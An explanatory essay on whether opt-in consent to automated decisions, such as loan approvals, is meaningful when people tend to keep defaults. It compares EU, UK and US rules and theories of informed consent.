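# Would opt-in consent to AI decision-making be meaningful, given default effects?

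## Automated decisions, consent and defaults

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person without a human meaningfully weighing the outcome. Lenders use software this way to approve or refuse loans. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), also lists landlords, employers, courts, government agencies, insurers, police and social media platforms among those whose AI systems make decisions that may affect people's rights.

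A law could allow a company or public body to make automated decisions about someone only if that person agrees, and some laws already require consent in certain cases. Such a rule seems to leave the choice to the person with the most at stake. But people tend to stay with the default, the option that applies if they do nothing, so a record of who agreed might reflect the layout of a form more than people's wishes. It is disputed whether this kind of consent would express a choice.

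### From data to outcome

Lending is a simple example of an automated decision. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, describes a bank that knows several facts about each applicant, such as income and promptness in paying debts. A formula combines these facts into a single score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The bank then sets a threshold and lends only to people who score above it.

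No threshold gets every case right, because some people with low scores would repay and some with high scores would not. The bank's choice of threshold depends on its goals. In the same explanation, a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and an unpaid one costs it $700. A loan to an applicant with probability *p* of repaying therefore earns the bank an average of 300*p* − 700(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.7. A bank that cares only about profit would turn away some applicants who would probably repay, such as someone with a 65% chance of doing so.

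An automated lending decision can rest on a simple formula. *Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades* (2026), a simulation study, models a fictional lender that scores applicants on five things: the size of the loan relative to the property's value, income, seniority at work, ready money as a share of the loan, and the monthly instalment. Each is sorted into a band that earns a set number of points. An applicant needs 200 of a possible 300 points, and 16.5% of applicants reach that threshold. This requires no AI, only arithmetic using bands and a threshold that the modellers chose. Seniority barely affects the result, because 99.95% of applicants fall into the same band and receive the same 13 points.

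*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes three ways that decision-making software gets its rules. In the first, programmers turn rules that people have already written down, such as an agency's policy on who qualifies for a benefit, into code. In the second, software learns to imitate human judgement, as essay-marking programs do with human graders. In the third, a program searches past records for patterns that predict something of interest, such as repayment, and derives a rule that nobody had in mind beforehand.

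### When the score is only advice

The same score can go to a person who then decides. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives examples of both human and automated decisions. In one example of a human decision, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. In one example of an automated decision, a bank's program analyses a customer's spending and repayments and immediately decides whether to offer a higher credit limit. No member of staff looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result.

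Human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer could have changed the outcome and was in a position to know when to. The ICO expects the reviewer to look at the relevant data, understand the system's limitations and have the authority to overrule it, all before the decision takes effect. Designing the system is not enough, because that happens before anyone applies. Entering the data is not enough either, and spot-checking falls short because some decisions still go out without human review.

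In practice the two kinds of decision sit side by side in one organisation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that sorts applicants into low, moderate and high risk, then approves the low group, rejects the high group and marks the middle one for review. If the review is a real one, a person weighs the doubtful cases and software settles the rest. The automated share can be very large. At Upstart, a US company whose AI models banks and credit unions use for lending, 91% of loans in the third quarter of 2025 went through with no human intervention from the company, as PYMNTS reported in *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. (That is a share of loans made, so it leaves open how the company handled the applications that failed.)

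Organisations sometimes describe their own systems incorrectly. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*, many employers told the regulator that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that humans were often not meaningfully involved. An applicant who agreed to "decision support" from such an employer would not have agreed to the automated decision that was actually made.

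An applicant can have good reason to prefer either a human decision or an automated one. A person can tell a loan officer that the credit file contains a mistake, whereas an automated application may have no field for saying so. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system for deciding who qualified for a state-provided caregiver, which asked about foot problems. An assessor recorded that one applicant had none, because the applicant was an amputee. A human decision maker would have seen the absurdity at once. But human decision makers are inconsistent. Two applicants with identical finances can get different answers from different officers, or from the same officer on different days, while software applies one rule to everybody and is quicker. Applicants may therefore sensibly differ in which they prefer, which is a large part of the case for asking them.

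### Data use and the decision are separate questions

People can be asked to consent to the use of their data or to having a machine make decisions about them. Both requests often appear in the same paragraph of small print, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to both.

*What is ADM?*, a page of the ICO's draft guidance, uses an example to distinguish profiling from automated decision-making. An insurer's software reads drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as safe or unsafe, and turns the classification into a risk score. The insurer then sets the premium from the score with no human involved. Reading the posts and producing the score is profiling, which means using personal information to evaluate or predict something about a person. Setting the premium from the score is the automated decision. A driver could object to the profiling even if a human underwriter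 set every premium.

The same holds for a loan. One applicant might let the lender use a full credit record and a year of bank statements but refuse an automated decision and ask for a loan officer to read them instead. Another, in a hurry, might be glad to have software decide, but only from the answers on the form, and refuse to hand over bank statements. Both choices are coherent, since the first applicant worries about being judged without a hearing and the second about who gets to look through the bank account.

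In online advertising, refusing the result often does not stop the data use. *Personal Data Processing for Behavioural Targeting* (2025) discusses a central website where large advertising companies let people opt out of targeted adverts. The companies promise only to stop showing such adverts, and may go on collecting data about the people who opted out. Choosing which advert to show someone matters much less than refusing them a mortgage, but in both cases people who opt out may think they have refused more than they have.

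Consent to the decision also addresses a different worry. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) treats automated decision systems as a question of power, namely when it is morally permissible for one party to decide about another in this way. A lender that obtained every item in an applicant's file properly could still owe the applicant an answer to that question.

### Defaults, opt-in, opt-out and active choice

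A default is what happens to a person who does nothing. Under an opt-in rule, a practice applies only to people who agree to it, so the default is that it does not apply. Under an opt-out rule, it applies to everyone who does not refuse. Active choice has no default and requires a person to pick an option before going on.

Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, gives the example of overdraft protection, where a bank honours a payment larger than the account balance and charges a fee. The bank could enrol every new customer unless they opt out, or enrol only those who opt in. The service, the fee and the customer's freedom to choose are the same under both rules, which differ only in whether customers who make no choice are enrolled.

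Defaults are one part of what economists and lawyers call choice architecture, the way options are presented. It also includes the order of the options, their wording and the number of clicks each one takes. Someone always has to decide these things, since even a form with no default has to list one option before the other.

### A lender with 100,000 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 loan applications a year through its website, and either software or a loan officer can decide each one. The software gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100, approves anyone who scores at least 70, and answers within a minute. A loan officer sees the same file and score, can phone the applicant with questions, may decide against the score, and answers within three working days. The loan costs the same either way, and every applicant has agreed on an earlier page to the lender's use of the data,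 so the only remaining choice is whether software or a loan officer decides.

Under opt-in, the last page of the loan application has an empty box beside the words "I agree to an automated decision on my application". Software decides the application if the applicant ticks the box, and a loan officer decides it if the applicant leaves the box empty.

Under opt-out, the same page says that software will decide the application, and the empty box is labelled "I want a member of staff to decide instead". If the applicant presses "submit" without ticking the box, software makes the decision. Someone skimming the page could finish the application without noticing the choice.

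Under active choice, the loan application page shows two buttons of the same size, one for a decision by software and one for a decision by a member of staff. Neither is pre-selected, and the "submit" button stays grey until the applicant picks one, so an applicant who does nothing has not applied for a loan.

In all three versions, the lender ends the year with 100,000 entries, each showing whether an applicant was routed to staff or to the AI. The same entry can mean different things depending on the version. Under opt-in, a "staff" entry may mean that the applicant thought about it and wanted a human, or that the applicant never read the line. Under opt-out, it means that the applicant ticked a box to choose staff.

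### What a recorded choice says about a wish

If most people stay with the default, their recorded choices may not show what they want. Economists ordinarily infer preferences from choices, a method known as revealed preference. They conclude, for example, that someone who takes an apple when oranges are also available prefers apples, at least that day. Goldin points out that this method breaks down when the choice changes with something that has no bearing on what the person wants. Someone who takes whichever fruit is nearer, for instance, has not revealed a preference for either.

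Suppose a lender uses opt-in for one year, and 20,000 of its 100,000 applicants tick a box to have software decide their application. The next year it switches to opt-out, with 100,000 similar applicants, and 15,000 tick a box to have staff decide, which leaves 85,000 with the software. Assume that nobody would reject software when it is the default but ask for it when it is not. Then, under either rule, 20,000 applicants would go to the software and 15,000 would go to staff. These 35,000 are consistent choosers, who pick the same option whichever one is the default. The other 65,000 are default-sensitive choosers, who get whichever option is the default.

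The lender has learned something about the consistent choosers but next to nothing about the 65,000 people whose treatment depends on the rule. Consistent choosers favour software by 20,000 to 15,000, but Goldin argues that there is generally no reason to think the rest lean the same way. People with more experience of a decision, for example, may be less swayed by a default and also have different preferences. Goldin and Reck have since developed a formal framework for the problem and applied it to automatic enrolment in pension plans.

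As Goldin acknowledges, the argument assumes that the default is irrelevant to what people want, and an observer has to judge whether that is true in each setting. Some applicants may take the lender's default as advice about which route is better, and come to prefer it. Others may mildly prefer a loan officer, but not enough to look for a box, so keeping the default is a good decision about a small matter. Their silence would then be some evidence of what they want, though much weaker than a considered yes or no. An observer could not tell from the file which applicants had these reasons and which never saw the line of text.

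The two rules also leave different answers uncertain. Under opt-out, the acceptances are uncertain, because only 20,000 of the 85,000 people recorded as accepting an automated decision would have asked for one. Under opt-in, the refusals are uncertain, because 65,000 of the 80,000 people who refused would have let the software decide had that been the default. The default cannot explain why the other 20,000 accepted under opt-in, since they had to tick a box. The wording of the request, the number of times the lender repeated it or the consequences of refusing may still have influenced them.

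## What existing laws do when a person does nothing

In the lender example, the lender chose what would happen to applicants who ticked nothing. In many places a legislature has already made that choice. The European Union bans automated decisions with serious effects by default, while the UK has allowed them by default since February 2026. American states mostly let software decide and give people some way to object. The easiest way to compare these laws is to ask who decides the application of someone who skims the notices, ticks no boxes and sends no emails.

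### The European ban

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved as examples of decisions that affect people to a similar degree. Article 22 would clearly cover the lender's software, but it would not cover most targeted advertising.

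Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right" not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions, but the word leaves open whether they must invoke it to be protected. The EU's data protection authorities, in guidelines they adopted in 2017, read the article as a prohibition rather than an opt-out rule, and the EU's Court of Justice agreed in 2023. An organisation can therefore break the rule even if none of the people affected has invoked it.

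The ban has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Only the consent exception, which corresponds to the lender's opt-in form, depends on what the person says beforehand.

A lender that qualifies for the contract exception can send all 100,000 applications to the software without asking the applicants, including those who would have refused. The exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". Under the 2017 guidelines, it is not necessary if the organisation has another effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. An employer might pass that test if it received so many applications for one job that people could not sift them all in reasonable time. A lender whose loan officers can answer every applicant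 within three days would struggle to pass it.

Where a law authorises the decision, the legislature sets the default. Germany's tax code, for example, lets the tax office assess a return entirely by software. The return includes a free-text field for anything the taxpayer thinks an official should look at, and filling it in stops the return from being assessed fully automatically. This works as an opt-out, but it does not look like a consent form, and a taxpayer who leaves the field blank may not realise that this allows the return to be assessed without an official reading it.

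A person who agrees to an automated decision still has rights. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22 requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. (Where it relies on a specific law, that law has to supply the safeguards.) All 20,000 applicants who ticked the lender's opt-in box could therefore have a human look again if the software turned them down, but only if they asked. A person can stay silent before or after the decision, and even the European rule does little for someone who stays silent after a refusal.

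People may also stay silent because they do not know that software made the decision. The GDPR requires organisations to disclose automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a company cannot refuse to answer simply by citing trade secrets. Yet Rijo writes that most people discover such a decision by using their right of access, which means asking the organisation what data it holds on them. Someone who never asks may never learn that there was a decision to contest.

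The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which software may use in these decisions only with the person's explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. A life insurer that wants software alone to set premiums from medical records cannot rely on the contract alone, so it will probably have to ask for explicit consent.

Outside sensitive data, a firm has good reasons to prefer the contract exception. People may not consent, and the GDPR lets those who do withdraw their consent later, so a lender that relies on consent has to keep enough loan officers for everyone who says no, while one that relies on contract needs only enough staff for the people who complain. The GDPR does not require firms to report publicly which exception they use, so finding out how often they choose consent would mean reading their privacy notices or asking them. The incentives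 suggest that firms use consent as a fallback, which would make the European consent rule less important in practice than its place in the law implies.

### Who made the decision

An organisation can also avoid the question of consent by describing its software as an adviser. The Court of Justice considered a version of this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it gave only a general outline. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

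The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the bank had not calculated the score and could not explain it, while the agency had not refused the loan and would not owe an explanation. According to Rijo, the ruling brought credit bureaus as well as lenders under Article 22.

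A silent applicant has filled in a form for the bank but probably none for the agency, so the agency has no obvious moment to ask for consent. It usually has no contract with the applicant either, which leaves the exception for decisions that a law authorises. The court sent the case back for a German judge to decide whether national law gave SCHUFA that authority, and expressed serious doubts that it did.

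A similar problem can arise inside a single company, because the 2017 guidelines do not count "a token review" as human involvement. If the lender's officers almost always follow the software's score, the 80,000 applicants who did not tick the opt-in box may have received automated decisions without agreeing to them.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026) describes how Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customer reviews fell too low, and closed them permanently if the poor reviews continued. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were closed. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the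 fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

The ban protected drivers when the software cut them off, whether or not they had objected, but enforcing it in this case relied on some of them complaining. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The conduct dated from 2018 to 2022 and the board reported the fine in October 2026, so some drivers waited about eight years. An administrative fine also goes to the state, not to the people who lost work.

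### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law listed as COM(2025) 837 in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. One change would have replaced the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions in Article 22 with permission for organisations to make them under a contract, under a law or with explicit consent.

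On paper this changes little, since "forbidden unless A, B or C" and "allowed only if A, B or C" permit the same decisions. But courts tend to read exceptions to a ban more narrowly than a list of permissions. A right also belongs to a person, who can rely on it in court. The Commission also added a substantive change, under which a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

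That addition matters more than the rewording. On the narrow reading of "necessary", a lender with capable loan officers cannot easily use the contract exception, so it has to ask applicants for consent. Under the Commission's wording, having loan officers no longer counts against the lender, so it might send all 100,000 applications to the software and delete the consent question from the form. It would still have to show that the automated decision was necessary in some sense, and it is uncertain how strictly a court would judge that. If the court were lenient, the lender would not have to seek consent, and the question of whether that consent was meaningful would not arise.

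The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, undid part of the proposal. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22 from the Council's first draft. In April, the Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) described a compromise that kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions".

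The looser view of contracts survived, however, in the preamble. According to the April note, an organisation should not have to prove that only software could take the decision in order to show necessity. A May version of the preamble, also from the Council of the European Union, states that software may decide alone even where a human could have made the decision. If the organisation has several equally effective automated systems to choose from, it should use the least intrusive, but the comparison does not include a human loan officer. A preamble is not binding in the way an article is, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

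The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, records no further change to the Article 22 amendment or this part of the preamble. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's provisions on the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention automated decisions. If the June wording was kept in October, governments want to keep the ban and widen the main exception to it.

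Parliament has not yet settled its own position. A joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (June 2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament's position in February 2027, after which the institutions negotiate a final text. Article 22 applies as it stands until they finish.

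### Permission first: the United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own copy of Article 22 until 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. A British lender no longer has to show that an automated decision is necessary for a contract or that the applicant agreed to it, but it still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using the applicant's data.

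Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about such decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards closely resemble the European ones, but the EU also requires the decision to fall under one of three exceptions, while in the UK the safeguards are most of the protection a person gets. If someone applies to a British lender and does nothing more, software will make the decision, and any refusal will stand.

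The old approach survives mainly for sensitive data. Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that rely on such data, and explicit consent is one basis for allowing them. A British life insurer that uses medical records may therefore have to ask for explicit consent where a British mortgage lender would not need to. Article 22D lets ministers make further regulations, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

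British law has moved most of the choice from before the decision to after it. This spares people ticking another box on a form, and many applicants who get their loan in a minute will have no complaint. But anyone who wanted a loan officer from the start has no general right to one and has to wait for a refusal before asking.

### Objecting and appealing in the United States

California comes closest to giving people the choice beforehand, but as an opt-out. The state's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and their main duties apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. Businesses that use it must notify people beforehand and offer a way to opt out. If a person does nothing, the software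 decides.

However, the business can choose to replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, and the applicant has no say in that choice. If the applicant does nothing, software decides in either case. An applicant who is paying attention can use an opt-out to keep the software from deciding, but can appeal only after it has decided, and must then argue against an existing result.

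For some decisions about work and education, California's rules may give a person neither an opt-in nor an opt-out. A business need not offer the opt-out when it uses automated decision-making technology solely to assess whether someone can do a job or a course, provided that the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay. In those cases, someone who reads the notice carefully is in the same position as someone who skips it, because saying no has no legal effect.

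The California rules name lending as a significant decision, but they may not cover a bank's ordinary loan file. The state privacy statute they rest on does not apply to personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. Where the opt-out does apply, a company cannot remove it through a waiver in its terms of service, because the statute voids any contract term that waives a customer's rights under it.

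Other states had opt-outs earlier. Virginia's privacy law, in force since 2023, lets residents opt out of profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Because the right covers the profiling itself, it applies at an earlier stage than a right against the final decision. But it too protects only residents who use it.

Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's duties, and resembles the Californian appeal more than the Californian opt-out. Software may take part in a decision without the person's agreement, and the person can seek human review after an adverse result. The law replaces Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, which let people appeal against adverse decisions but required human review only if it was technically feasible. A company could also withhold the appeal if it was not in the person's best interest, for example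 because delay might endanger a life. A right to human review therefore does not always guarantee a new decision by a person, and what it does guarantee depends on the statute.

### Laws that require a yes

Illinois has one of the few laws that allow an automated assessment only with the person's consent. Its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, covers employers that ask applicants to record video interviews and then use AI to analyse them. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that it may use AI, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses to evaluate them, and obtain their consent. The employer may not use AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented.

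This act has the clearest rule on silence, which is that the employer can't use AI to analyze the interview if the applicant doesn't answer. But it doesn't require the employer to have a person watch the video instead, offer a live interview, or keep the applicant in the running. Suppose an employer invites 500 people to record an interview and 50 do not agree to the analysis. This act would not stop the employer from having AI score the other 450 and drawing its shortlist from them, so the 50 might not be assessed at all.

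The lender's opt-in form was better for applicants than the Illinois act, because those who left the box empty went to a loan officer who could approve the same loan at the same price. An opt-in law can prohibit AI from deciding unless the applicant consents, without requiring an alternative like this. Whether consent means much under such a law depends on what applicants expected to happen if they refused, and the Illinois act lets the employer decide what happens to those who refuse.

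The act is also narrow. It does not apply to an Illinois employer that uses software to rank written CVs but not to analyze video. A separate Illinois law, in force since January 2026, requires employers to notify people when they use AI in hiring and forbids uses that discriminate, but it does not require consent. An applicant could therefore refuse to let software analyze their video interview, but could not refuse to let software decide whether to invite them to record one.

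Maryland has a comparable rule for facial recognition. An employer may not use it to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. Maryland specifies the form of consent in more detail than Illinois does, and the waiver must include a statement of whether the applicant has read it. But the waiver covers only the capture of the face, not what the employer then decides or whether a person makes that decision.

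### Decisions that consent cannot authorise

Some rules apply whether or not the person consents. France's data protection law of January 1978, an early forerunner of Article 22, barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The rule contains no exception for a defendant who agrees, and one would make little sense because the public also has an interest in how courts reach their judgments.

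Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment as well. Consent is not an exception, so an applicant in France cannot agree to let software judge from a video how enthusiastic they seem, although an applicant in Illinois can.

Such a ban avoids the problem with defaults because it leaves no record of choices to misread. It also overrides people who would have agreed for good reasons. A complete ban on automated lending, for example, would deny a one-minute answer to the 20,000 applicants who ticked a box to get it. Legislators have mostly kept such bans for cases where they thought few people could have a good reason to agree, or where people seemed likely to agree under pressure, as in a job interview.

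The table sets out what each rule does for a person who says nothing before the decision, and what that person can do afterwards.

| Rule | If the person says nothing beforehand | What the person can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22, consent exception | Software may not decide alone | After a yes, ask for human intervention and contest the decision |
| EU, Article 22, contract exception | Software decides | Ask for human intervention and contest the decision |
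| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Software decides, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Ask for human intervention and contest the decision |
| California, opt-out version (from 2027) | Software decides | Opt out of further use |
| California, appeal version (from 2027) | Software decides | Appeal to a human who can overturn the decision |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from 2027) | Software may decide | Seek human review of an adverse decision |
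| Illinois, video interviews | AI may not evaluate the video | The act guarantees no other interview |
| EU, emotion inference at work | AI may not do it, even with a yes | Complain to a regulator if an employer does it anyway |

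## What meaningful consent requires and how to test for it

A law that requires opt-in consent needs to specify what counts as consent. If a loan applicant ticks the lender's opt-in box while looking for the "submit" button, the lender has a record of agreement, but it is far from clear that the applicant has agreed to anything.

Much of the careful thinking about consent comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes medical consent as a legitimacy requirement. With some exceptions, such as severe danger to other people, a doctor may not carry out a substantial intervention on a capable adult without their sufficiently informed and voluntary consent, even if the treatment would help.

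### Authorisation and paperwork

Medical and legal writers usually break informed consent into five elements: someone discloses the facts, and the patient understands them, acts voluntarily, is competent to decide, and agrees. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, thought this list owed too much to malpractice law, which mostly concerns whether the doctor disclosed enough. A physician who needs an operation may already know all about it, and can then give informed consent without anyone explaining it.

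They define consent in its full sense as an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it by intentionally authorising a procedure, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. Compliance is not enough. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal, for example, has not given permission for it. Someone who authorises an act gives another person the right to carry it out and takes on some responsibility for what follows.

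Faden and Beauchamp reserved the term "informed consent" for medicine and research because it developed there, but they accepted that the idea could cover any substantially autonomous authorisation. On that reading, a loan applicant consents to an automated decision if they understand that no person will review their file, nobody has controlled their choice, and they tick the box to let the software decide. They need not understand how the software calculates the score. A patient can autonomously leave every medical decision to the doctor, and an applicant can likewise leave a loan decision to a machine. The definition requires substantial rather than full autonomy because Faden and Beauchamp rejected the view that true consent is never possible.

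They contrast this with effective consent, which is any agreement that satisfies an institution's rules. Someone can give either kind without the other. In one of their examples, a well-informed nineteen-year-old donates a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent is not legally effective, and her parents sue. A North Carolina statute allowed the opposite by treating a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient had not.

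All 20,000 ticked boxes in the lender's database satisfy the rule, so they count as effective consents. How many of those applicants authorised anything is a separate factual question.

Faden and Beauchamp saw no rational way to set a minimum share of effective consents that must be autonomous, such as 80%, and instead compared sets of rules with one another. Other things equal, one set is morally better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, fewer false positives (agreements that pass the rules without being substantially autonomous) and fewer false negatives (autonomous agreements that fail them). Institutions may also weigh cost and people's welfare, but anyone who departs from the autonomous standard has to justify doing so.

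### The European definition

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Consent to automated decisions under Article 22 must also be explicit. These are rules for effective consent, though their drafters were plainly thinking of autonomous consent.

"Unambiguous" excludes silence and pre-ticked boxes, so the lender's opt-out form could never produce valid consent in the EU. "Specific" means that people must be able to agree to each purpose separately, so the lender cannot bundle permission for an automated decision with permission to read bank statements. For consent to be "informed", guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, say that people must at least be told who controls the data, what it is for, what kinds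 of data are involved, that they can withdraw consent, and about any automated decision-making.

"Freely given" is the hardest of the four conditions to define. The regulation's preamble excludes consent from people who have no genuine choice or cannot refuse without detriment, and it casts doubt on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, as between employer and employee. On paper, the lender's form does well, because the loan costs the same either way and applicants who refuse get a loan officer instead, but how much pressure real applicants face is an empirical question.

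The idea behind the definition is older than the GDPR. *The role of consent in an algorithmic society*, by Custers, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, traces it to informational self-determination, the principle that people should decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others use information about them. Germany's Constitutional Court used the term in a landmark 1983 ruling. The drafters of France's 1978 data protection law, however, left consent out because they thought it would be of no use.

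### The case that consent is a fiction

Many scholars now sympathise with the French drafters. Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning the notice-and-consent approach "in droves". *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes a wider pattern in American law, which has come to rely more on consent even as doubts have grown about whether consent is feasible or has much moral force.

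Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, gives the fullest version of the argument as it applies to privacy. Consent is powerful because it permits acts that would otherwise be wrong, as an invitation to a dinner party permits what would otherwise be trespass. Fake consent is therefore harmful, because it makes a practice look legitimate when nobody has permitted it. Solove thinks opt-out rules plainly produce fake consent, since doing nothing shows only "inertia and inattention". He calls opt-in "far superior" but argues that it fails too.

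One reason is that people click without reading. A website could grey out the "accept" button until visitors had had time to read the terms, but that might take fifteen to thirty minutes, and visitors could do something else while they waited. Shortening the terms helps little, because a short notice leaves out the details that determine the risk. Solove makes the more radical claim that even reading the terms would not be enough. After more than twenty-five years of studying privacy, Solove cannot say with confidence whether to use a smart doorbell. Judging a single company properly would mean questioning its engineers, reading its contracts with other firms and examining its algorithms and training data, and there are thousands of companies to judge.

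Solove would keep consent, because some people want to trade data for discounts or free services and the law should let them. But consent would give a company only a weak licence, which a regulator could void. The company would also have duties to obtain consent properly, respect reasonable expectations, act loyally and avoid unreasonable risks. In the lender's case, ticking the box would let the software decide, but the lender could not use that consent as a defence if the software worked badly.

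Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, agree that existing consent mechanisms rest on an illusion but argue that the problem can be fixed. They propose that whoever asks for consent should have to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the terms that matter. Companies already test understanding this way in online staff training. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) lists techniques designers could use, including slower pacing, brief explanations, comprehension checks and showing people the text again. The lender might ask, "If you tick this box, will a member of staff look at your application before we decide?" and accept the tick only if the person answers no.

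A check like that would catch the applicant who was looking for the "submit" button. It would help less with Solove's doorbell, because a company can only test people on facts it has and chooses to disclose. The check also takes up everyone's time, and some researchers on interface design say good consent should be "unburdensome." The legal scholar Corren wants regulators to count the burden that consent requests place on individuals, as they already count the burden of regulation on firms.

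Courts use a test that is easier to apply. Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, an invited response to Solove, points to American cases on online contracts, in which courts ask whether the customer had reasonably conspicuous notice and unambiguously agreed. In *Sgouros v. TransUnion* (2016), a federal appeals court refused to presume that people who click a box know about terms they could see only by scrolling or following a link. Judges could apply this test by looking at the lender's form, without finding out what anyone understood. Its weakness is that people may not read even a conspicuous sentence.

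The best defense of the lender's form is that it isn't much like a privacy notice. Solove limits the argument to privacy consent. Richards and Hartzog (2019), also severe critics, catalogue consent that is unwitting, coerced or given by people who lack the capacity in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*. But they think digital consent is most likely to be valid when people face the choice rarely, can easily imagine the harm, and have reason to take it seriously. Cookie banners meet none of these conditions, but most people apply for few loans, can easily picture a rejection, and care about the money.

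Some of Solove's worry still applies here. An applicant does not know whether the software or the loan officer is more likely to approve someone in their position, which is probably what they would most like to know. A rule could at least close this gap by requiring the lender to work out the answer from its own records and print it beside the box. The choice would also no longer be rare if every landlord, insurer and employer started asking people to make it.

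### What a required act does for people who are not paying attention

An opt-in rule protects people who never consider the choice, which arguments about whether people understand what they agree to can obscure. A loan applicant who never reads the consent line, for example, has their application decided by a loan officer instead of an AI. *Consent as Friction* (Guggenberger, 2024) defends strict consent rules on roughly this ground, arguing that they make intrusive practices harder to authorise and so protect people even if few choose carefully. Large online platforms used to bury permission to use people's data in their standard terms. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Meta in July 2023, they had to either give up personalised advertising or ask for informed consent, which limited what they could do before any user had thought about the choice.

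Asking also shows respect, because it treats the decision as the applicant's to make, and people seem to find a yes more meaningful when it took some effort. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021), a review of 61 studies, mentions research in which people saw organ donation as more altruistic in countries where donors have to opt in. Other research found that charitable donors seemed less self-motivated when a default was used.

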